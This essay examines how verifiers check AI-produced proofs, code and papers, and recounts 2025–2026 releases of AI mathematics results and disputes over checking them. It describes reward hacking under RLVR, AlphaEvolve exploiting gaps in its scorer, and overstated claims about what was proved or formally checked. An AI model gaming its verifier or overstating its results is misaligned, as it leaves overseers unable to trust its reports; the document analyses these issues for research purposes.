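# Speed, correctness and the gaming of verifiers in AI-assisted research

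## What does it mean for a verifier to check AI-produced research?

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and whole research papers, and some of this work settles long-open questions. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model working on its own disproved Erdős's planar unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). Someone still has to check that such results are right. An expert may need days to read a long proof, while a model can produce the next one in minutes, so developers hand much of the checking to machines.

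A *generator* is the AI system that produces a result, and a *verifier* is any procedure that accepts or rejects it. The verifier can be a ten-line program, another AI model or a person working by hand. A verifier's *specification* is the precise statement of what it checks, which may differ from what people wanted.

### A program that passes its tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. The task was to write a function that returns the elements two lists share, without duplicates and in ascending order. ChatGPT's function found the shared elements and sorted them, but its last line turned the sorted list into a set, a data type that discards duplicates and does not preserve order.

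The function returns the correct answers, [], [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], on three of HumanEval's test inputs. On a fourth input, where both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8]. It passed the first three by luck, because the standard version of Python keeps a small set in eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by eight. So 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, but 8 has remainder zero and comes out first.

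The specification here requires only three particular outputs for three particular inputs, and the program meets it. But people wanted a function that works on any two lists, so the program is an *accepted error*, a wrong result that the verifier accepts. When Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests about 80-fold, measured success rates across 26 models fell by as much as 28.9%.

Verifiers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct work, which gives a *wrongly rejected result*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives a simple example in which the answer key has "1/2", the generator writes "0.5", and a checker that compares the two character by character rejects the answer. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of part of a benchmark built from 500 real issues in open-source projects. At least 59.4% of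 the audited problems had software tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Two rates describe these mistakes:

$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{correct}).$$

Estimating either one requires a better source of truth than the verifier. An *audit* is an independent, more reliable check of whether an accepted result is correct. A programmer who reads ChatGPT's function and notices the last line has audited it.

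### From proof checkers to referees

Formal proof checkers come closest to settling a question without error. In *formalisation*, a mathematician or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. A small core program, the *kernel*, then makes the final check of the proof. Such a checker is an *exact verifier*, a program meant to decide one precisely stated question without error. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, kernel acceptance gives a much stronger guarantee of correctness. The guarantee is only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. As Gupta and Joshi point out, it does not cover whether the formal statement encodes the intended problem. A formal statement that differs from the informal claim behind it is a *misformalisation*.

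Formal proof can also be hard to get. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) worked on 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects by rewriting programs. To be certain about one three-dimensional construction, they had another AI system produce a Lean proof. That worked because the argument was elementary and Lean's library already contained the necessary steps. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for the AI prover of the time, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

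A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows only that the program behaved as expected on those inputs, and the tests may not match the task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding jobs, are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete work passes. Others require details that the instructions never mentioned.

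Numerical scorers return a number instead of a verdict, and the user keeps whatever scores best. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an example from circle packing, in which the generator proposes centres for the circles and the scorer rejects malformed proposals and returns the radius the centres allow. A high score shows that this arrangement achieves this radius, up to rounding. A person or a prover would still have to prove that no arrangement does better, or that the pattern continues for larger numbers of circles.

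A scorer can also fail when it has to enforce a condition at infinitely many points. To check that a function never goes below zero, for example, it samples the function at finitely many points, and the function can drop below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this problem with AlphaEvolve, which sometimes found loopholes in the scorer instead of genuine solutions. They call this a "cheating phenomenon".

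An informal proof or a research paper usually has no answer to compute and compare, so developers ask a model to judge it. A *learned verifier* is a trained model that judges or scores outputs, and it can be wrong in ways nobody wrote down. Its acceptance establishes only that this model, given this output and these instructions, produced a favourable verdict. How strongly that verdict supports the output's correctness depends on the verifier's error rates, which can be large. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with known answers. A language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based comparison with the answer key accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. The language model had higher rates of both kinds of error, but unlike the rule-based check, it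 can grade work that has no answer key.

Human referees are the least exact verifiers, because two referees may apply different specifications, and neither has written theirs down. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. They were reviewing old issues without their usual automated checks, so everyday review may be more consistent, but this is still a lot of noise. Even after correcting for it, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style, and others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

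A more exact verifier is not necessarily more useful. A kernel checks a narrow property almost perfectly. Referees are bad at the broader judgment they have to make, but that judgment is closer to what people care about, which is whether the result is any good.

### Training against a verifier

A verifier's verdict can also serve as a training signal. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The generator attempts a problem, say in school arithmetic. A program extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key, and the attempt earns a fixed reward if the two match and nothing if they do not. The training algorithm then adjusts the generator to increase

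$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $v(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to problem $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator as it stood before. The second term is a penalty for drifting far from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Over many rounds, the kinds of answer that the verifier accepts become more frequent. Correctness enters the formula only through $v$, so an accepted error earns exactly as much as a right answer.

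*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score in ways that do not produce the result the score was meant to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a reward is hackable if one version of the generator can get more of it than another while doing worse at the true goal. Suppose one version solves the list exercise properly 60% of the time and otherwise writes programs that fail the tests. A second version solves it properly 50% of the time, and another 30% of the time writes the program with the faulty last line, which passes the tests. The second version is rewarded on 80% of its attempts but is correct less often than the first. The *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is three in eight for the second version.

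All of this can happen without the model intending to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, says that the validity of an evaluation's measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

Economists knew the general problem long before RLVR. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses an earlier list of four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, the measure is an imperfect proxy for the goal, as height is for basketball ability, so a team that drafts on height alone will partly select players whose height overstates their ability. The extremal kind arises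 when selection reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. The causal kind arises when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and the adversarial kind when another party exploits the measure for its own ends. Reward hacking can involve several of these at once.

The damage from Goodhart's law depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model, $M = G + \xi$, in which the measured score $M$ is the true value $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, which makes very large ones extremely rare, the effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than that of the true value, then among the top scores a higher $M$ goes with a *lower* $G$. A verifier's average error can therefore be a poor guide to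 its reliability, since a few huge overestimates are enough to cause damage if the generator can produce the outputs that receive them.

### Three meanings of "optimised"

People describe a verifier as optimised in three different senses, and the consequences differ.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the generator against a fixed verifier, so the generator's output moves toward whatever the verifier accepts. Search has a similar effect without training. AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps the programs that score best, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats.

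Developers can also optimise the verifier itself by training a model on answers marked right or wrong until its verdicts match the marks. This can lower its error rates on similar answers without making it a much better training signal. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained verifier that classifies answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker but beat that checker by only 0.8 points when used as a source of reward.

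Whoever runs the verifier has to pay for it, and tunes it for cost and speed. The enlarged HumanEval averages 764 tests per exercise, so Liu and colleagues also built a reduced version with about 16, which they found caught wrong programs almost as well. One of their criteria for keeping a test was whether it caught wrong programs that other models had already written. That is sensible for a one-off evaluation, but a generator in training can make new mistakes that these tests may not catch. *Tulu 3* used GPT-4o to compare answers for an earlier stage of training, choosing it for ease of use, price and speed from several models that performed about equally well.

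### When most accepted results are wrong

A verifier with a low error rate can still accept mostly wrong results if correct ones are rare, even when nothing has been trained against it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate results are correct, and the verifier accepts all 20 along with 5% of the 980 wrong ones. It then accepts 69 results, of which 49, or 71%, are wrong.

In general, if a fraction $b$ of candidates is correct, the hacked share is

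$$q = \frac{\rho^+(1-b)}{\rho^+(1-b) + (1-\rho^-)\,b}.$$

If the generator is right half the time, $q$ drops below 5% with the same verifier. If only 2% of candidates are correct, the verifier must accept at most about one in every 440 wrong results to bring $q$ down to 10%. Correct candidates are likely to be scarcest on hard open problems, where a claimed solution also attracts the most attention.

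*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. The agent's built-in verifier, a model that reads proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 responses. Mathematicians could mark 200 of them definitely right or wrong, and 137 of those 200 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.

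The match with the 71% above is partly coincidence. At least 9% of the problems got a technically correct answer, compared with 2% in the example. Counting one candidate per problem, the verifier must have accepted at least a fifth of the wrong candidates, far more than the 5% in the example.

The other 63 responses were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 50 solved some other reading of the problem, often a trivial one. A better proof checker would not have caught these, because their proofs were valid for the wrong specification.

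In this case the mathematicians did their audit before they published, but two pressures work against doing so. First, developers compete for credit, customers and investment, and an audit takes time, so they have a reason to announce a result as soon as the verifier accepts it, before anyone has separated the 20 from the 49. Second, training that rewards acceptance favours wrong results that the verifier accepts over those it rejects, so a verifier that starts out accepting 5% of wrong results may come to accept a larger share.

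## What happened when companies released AI mathematics faster than people could check it?

Between October 2025 and December 2026, AI companies went from announcing a few results on social media to releasing hundreds in one day. In that time, they changed their pre-release checks several times.

### Ten Erdős problems with known solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. His colleague Sébastien Bubeck made similar claims. *AI and Math State of the Art* reports that GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database that listed the problems as open, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his site meant that Bloom himself did not know of a solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5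 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

The solutions themselves were presumably correct, since mathematicians had already published them. Weil was wrong to think they were new. He had in effect used the database's "open" label as a verifier, and the label meant less than he assumed. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because it accepts any correct proof, old or new. Checking for novelty would have taken little work, since GPT-5 had found the papers and someone only had to open them and see that they contained the answers.

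OpenAI researchers deleted or revised their posts and acknowledged what the model had done. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

### First Proof

Four months later, eleven mathematicians set a test for AI systems using problems whose solutions they had not published. Their project, First Proof, released ten lemmas (minor theorems used to prove larger ones) on 5 February 2026. The organisers kept their own proofs encrypted until 14 February, and the rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas to the AI systems' answers.

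The organisers also tried the problems on AI models. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the models produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only the proofs of the ninth and tenth were correct. Even this design did not completely rule out old answers. A proof nearly identical to the one for the ninth lemma already existed, and an archived copy of one organiser's website had a sketch of a proof for the first, though the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

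OpenAI spent the week running a model that it was still training. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six of their ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February the number was five. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that its proof of the second problem was wrong. Six proofs are a tiny sample, but OpenAI had picked them as its likely successes, and it had mathematicians on staff and outside experts to ask.

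The company's staff had also helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented. They passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called the effort a fast sprint and admitted that it was less clean than a controlled evaluation. The five proofs are therefore weak evidence of how often the model would have been right without help.

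The organisers tightened the rules for a second round in June, admitting only publicly available models and paying experts to grade the answers. The graders met at Harvard for two days. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, notes that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to patch, roughly the standard for a journal's "accept with minor revisions".

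Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to these terms. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. IMProofBench, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven by using the same ChatGPT model and adding a "council" of other models when it got stuck. The scores are ranges because some proofs had faults on the borderline between a small flaw and a real gap.

First Proof was the best-controlled check of the period, because the companies neither chose the problems nor graded the answers. It also took a lot of work to check only ten lemmas. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, called grading AI proofs a "painful, thankless task".

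### Outside readers in May, Lean certificates in August

OpenAI showed its disproof of the unit-distance conjecture to outside mathematicians before announcing it on 20 May 2026. They read it privately and wrote a companion paper. tokenfeed's *An AI disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years* contrasts this with Weil's posts seven months earlier and calls the review "the part that matters this time".

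In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years mathematicians believed that arrangements resembling square grids were about the best possible. In such a grid the number of unit-distance pairs grows slightly faster than $n$ but more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed positive $\delta$. OpenAI's model found an infinite family of arrangements with $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for one such $\delta$, which refutes that belief.

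The readers confirmed the argument and also reworked it. A comment under Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) described the version that the public saw as "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". These changes made the proof easier to follow but made it harder to tell what the AI had contributed. One of the mathematicians, Melanie Matchett Wood, pointed out that the model's paper did not properly reference closely related ideas in the literature. Unlike a proof-checking kernel, expert readers can catch a problem like this because they know the field.

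By the start of August, other mathematicians had written at least five papers that built on the result, including one that disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Follow-up work is a further check, since people have to understand an argument to use it.

Private reading works for one famous result but would be slow for ten at once. On 1 August OpenAI released ten results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as progress on long-standing problems in areas from sphere packing to lattice cryptography. An internal version of OpenAI's next major model, Astra, found the arguments, and people used it to write them up. It then formalised each argument in Lean.

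Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the Lean code contains no "sorry", the marker Lean programmers write where a step is missing. OpenAI also supplied a file listing twelve main results, with the exact name of each formal theorem and the axioms it used. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, points out that someone checking the translation has to read only those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had looked at the statements but peer review had not begun. OpenAI said that it took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and formal proofs.

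In May people had to follow the whole proof to check it, but in August they could leave the proof to Lean's kernel and check only that the formal statements matched what OpenAI claimed. This is much faster for anyone who can read Lean.

OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Its wording suggests a total for all ten, although the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each. He also noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried and failed to solve. That number is essential for judging the model's ability. It matters much less for judging whether the ten results are correct, because a kernel accepts wrong proofs so rarely that even thousands of failed attempts would be unlikely to leave an error among the accepted ones. This reasoning does not apply to results without a formal proof, and OpenAI released several hundred of those two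 months later.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts in a public GitHub repository, covering 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. By their count, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

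Some of the results were extraordinary. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians knew that the real parts of these zeros lie between 0 and 1, but they had never excluded more of that range than a narrowing sliver at each edge. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also excludes real parts below 1/8.

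Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said a human who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal. Other early reactions appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought of the zeta result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote that he was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two completely different problems.

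The success rate was about 9%, which affects how much readers should trust the papers that have no formal proof. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, did not explain how the company had checked those papers. If its method had let through 1% of the more than 3,600 failures, about 36 of the 372 results would be wrong.

OpenAI found its first errors within a day. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three, on a question in algebraic geometry, has the date 18 September in its file name, so OpenAI apparently had it for more than two weeks before releasing it.

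The Chinese financial news site 金融界 describes the other corrections in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载"停止与OpenAI合作"倡议* (2026). OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 more. It repaired some proofs, corrected some statements, clarified what some results assumed or depended on, and replaced one outdated citation.

Seventeen papers out of 722 is 2.4%, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because nobody could have read most of the papers in two days. If each of the four entrants in First Proof's June round answered every problem, the graders got through about 40 answers in two days. At that pace they would have needed 36 days for OpenAI's manuscripts, and the answers to First Proof's lemmas were surely much shorter than a 199-page paper on the zeta function.

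The sign error also shows that papers in a release like this do not fail independently. Another headline result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the question of whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's proof that no such algorithm exists is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers from the same release. When Leech and colleagues wrote about it on 10 October, nobody had confirmed either paper. Even if a referee found no mistake in the 62 pages, the proof could still fail because of a mistake in a paper it relies on.

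### How many of the papers had Lean proofs?

Many of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but published counts differ. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 300 formalised top-line results among 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. Three of the original 722 had been withdrawn. About five weeks later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean mathematics blog, put the share at around 45%.

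These figures are compatible. The 45% refers to papers with *some* Lean code, which is a looser test. OpenAI had also said it would keep adding formalisations as it obtained them. The gap is only about 25 papers.

The number of papers with Lean code matters less than what the code proves. Xena's post counts 290 theorems with Lean code and reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture.

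In those cases, OpenAI had supplied Lean code with the paper but had never said that the code covered the main theorem. Xena's author has the impression that OpenAI decided to publish while some of the formalisations were incomplete and released what it had. But readers who see Lean code next to a paper will easily assume that Lean has checked the paper's main claim. Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results came with "a complete Lean certificate proving correctness", which probably overstated what Lean had checked for some of them.

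Subtracting the 38 leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the main claim. If each belongs to a different paper, that is 35% of the 722 papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports a similar share with formal proofs, "about a third", although Quanta may have counted differently.

Even for these, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. In mid-November, Xena reported that people had still not run this and other basic checks on many of the papers, though its author had no reason to expect failures. The zeta result is one of the easiest to check because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematics library. Someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check.

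OpenAI has a reasonable defence of how it handled this. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, and OpenAI had warned in the repository that some of the results without formal versions could have problems. It promised to fix any problems quickly, and did. Every earlier version stays public, so anyone can see what changed. A spokesperson described the process as iterative, as it is for other research manuscripts. Leech and colleagues also call repairs on this scale normal in frontier mathematics.

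Human mathematicians also make mistakes, and peer review does not catch all of them. According to Quanta, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages. All the errors were minor and correctable, so they were less serious than the three withdrawals.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean works. Only papers without Lean code had to be withdrawn, but the withdrawals stemmed from a single underlying error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error would probably have occurred among those papers anyway. Lean's kernel is a better reason to trust the formalised results, because it would reject a proof that such an error had broken.

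Xena's post, five weeks after the release, still gave the number of retractions as three. That is more encouraging, but the number may be low because people had read few of the papers closely by then.

### What mathematicians objected to

Mathematicians were split between excitement and alarm, as The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) reports. Few of the objections were about the sign error.

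One complaint was that OpenAI could produce a result for perhaps a few hundred dollars and leave experts outside the company to check it. Signal Desk describes the burden of checking as falling on everyone else. Poor writing made the results harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". OpenAI had said in its announcement that it would improve the exposition in future releases.

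According to the same article, OpenAI's own model GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". A learned verifier can easily reject correct work, so the dismissal shows little about whether the result is correct. It does show that readers could not get a reliable answer just by asking a chatbot.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, complained in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that people considered the problems "solved" on the day of release, before mathematicians had any chance to verify the solutions. He believes results that Lean has checked, but regards this as close to an appeal to authority, and thinks mathematicians should still study a proof until it convinces them. This is partly a disagreement about what proofs are for. A kernel's check of the right statement is better evidence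 that it is true than most referees can give, but it does very little to help people understand why.

The release also went against some of the advice OpenAI had asked for. The company had recently helped assemble an advisory group of leading mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. In guidelines published on 29 September, the group asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, because this risked creating a two-tier system in which the companies outrun everyone else. It also asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

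OpenAI followed this advice only in part. It gave the number of problems tried and the average computing cost, and it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. But it kept testing private models because, it said, evaluating them on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists faster (quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). It also said that it wanted the results to enable further progress in mathematics, was working to release the model responsibly, and would fund workshops and conferences on major AI results.

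Before the October release, more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which OpenAI acknowledged in August, also raised concerns. After the release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics went further, describing the publication of 700 documents at once as a display of power and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reposted the statement, according to 金融界.

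The association also complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) dismissed this complaint by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all his new identities. Aaronson still thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. He also expects that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, which is one of his reasons for keeping human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

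The association's complaint seems weak where it objects to solving problems. Mathematicians rarely wait for permission to prove something, and a correct proof of a result that people have wanted for decades is valuable whoever produces it. The objection to leaving strangers to check the proofs is much stronger, and OpenAI could have addressed much of it by waiting until more of the formalisations were finished.

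### Navier–Stokes, VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis

A month before the October release, OpenAI was in a dispute over a result for a different reason. In September 2026 it published a proof that settled a case of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. TechSpot reports that 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, using the same internal model that later produced the October papers.

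Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas, and then spent about $15 million on computing to solve it. OpenAI denied this.

The dispute was about credit. A proof can be correct and still rest on someone else's unpublished idea, which a proof checker cannot detect. Similarly, the mathematics in Weil's 2025 posts was sound, but the claim about who had solved the problems was wrong. As formal proof makes correctness easier to settle, more disputes may be about where the ideas came from. Settling them requires records of what the model had access to and what its operators told it. OpenAI mostly did not publish these records in October.

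Correctness became easier to settle in the second half of 2026 because AI systems got much better at formalisation. Quanta recounts that a May paper from Meta on formalising 26 mathematics textbooks was riddled with errors. In early September, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the formalisation had worked. By 9 November, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. A company that wanted a formal proof before publishing no longer had to wait months.

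On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products of entries, some added and some subtracted, and the permanent is the same sum with every product added. You can compute the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The companies' proofs show that this is impossible for the permanent.

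OpenAI's August release had included a much weaker result about the same quantity, that an arithmetic formula for the permanent must have size at least of order $n^4/\log n$, which is only polynomial. Less than four months later, two companies published proofs of the full separation on the same day. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as Aaronson noted on his blog that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. So although the timing looks like a race, neither company in this case had to give up formal checking to publish quickly.

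The Riemann hypothesis was also proved in November, with AI assistance, and Lean has checked the proof. In October the mathematician Frank Calegari had described the 7/8 result as something nobody imagined proving "without also getting RH", and the full proof arrived within two months. Even comparing the formal and informal statements is easy for this theorem, because Lean's mathematics library already had a definition of the hypothesis only a few lines long, which mathematicians had written before any AI system had a proof of it.

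## Why do companies publish before checking is finished, and does automated checking help?

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers without formal proofs. Seven weeks later it published its proof of VP ≠ VNP with a Lean version, this time waiting for the check. How long a company waits depends on what it loses by waiting and on who bears the consequences if the result is wrong.

### Who gains from being first, and who pays

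A company that solves a famous problem first gets the credit, which also serves as advertising. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that OpenAI promoted its GPT-6 Astra model with new results on decades-old problems. Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics, and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told a summit that within a year models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields. Few customers need a theorem about lattice cryptography, but customers, investors and job-seeking researchers all want to know which company is ahead, and solving a famous problem is a sign of that they can easily understand.

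A company can announce a result without giving outsiders what they need to assess it. After the unit-distance result in May, Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist of computing at Leiden University, complained in The New York Times' *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026) of a pattern in which the public gets a "flashy promotional video" while the company keeps its prompts, training data and computing costs secret. Outside mathematicians had read the proof before the announcement, so his complaint was more about what the result showed of the model's ability than about whether the proof was correct.

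Much of the work of checking falls on people who get none of these benefits. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026), the Fields medallist Martin Hairer says of AI proofs that "it's actually quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right". The New York Times reports that by June, journal editors were complaining of a flood of plausible AI-generated papers and proofs with errors that mathematicians found hard to spot. An editor who receives such a paper has to find a referee, and if the referee misses the error, later researchers may build on it.

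The best numbers on this burden come from arXiv, the server where most mathematicians and physicists post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then almost doubled again, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, more than one for every five papers.

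On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. One person would need thirty years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at that rate. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

The cap has obvious weaknesses. It applies only to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. It also treats good and bad papers alike. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, notes that even rejected submissions count towards the limit, and objects that the supply of moderators now determines how much science enters the record each month. Despite the cap, submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

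In May arXiv had tried to penalize careless authors instead, announcing a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

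Most of these submissions presumably come from individual researchers using AI tools, so arXiv's figures do not measure the harm caused by AI companies' haste. They do show what happens when papers become much easier to write but not to moderate.

### A model of when to publish

A simple model shows how these incentives affect checking. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a company has a new result and must decide how many weeks, $t$, to spend checking it. Being first is worth $V$, and publishing a wrong result costs the company $L$. The probability that the result is wrong starts at $e_0$ and falls as checking goes on, so that $e(t) = e_0\exp(-kt)$, where $k$ is the rate at which checking removes errors. A rival publishes first at rate $h$, which leaves the company a probability $\exp(-ht)$ of still being first after $t$ weeks. If it loses the race, it gets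 nothing. Its expected payoff is

$$\exp(-ht)\,\big(V - L\,e(t)\big).$$

Waiting a little longer costs the company $h(V - Le)$ per week in lost chances of being first, and gains it $kLe$ per week in avoided errors. The company should publish when these are equal, which happens when the remaining probability of error is

$$e^* = \frac{hV}{(h+k)L}.$$

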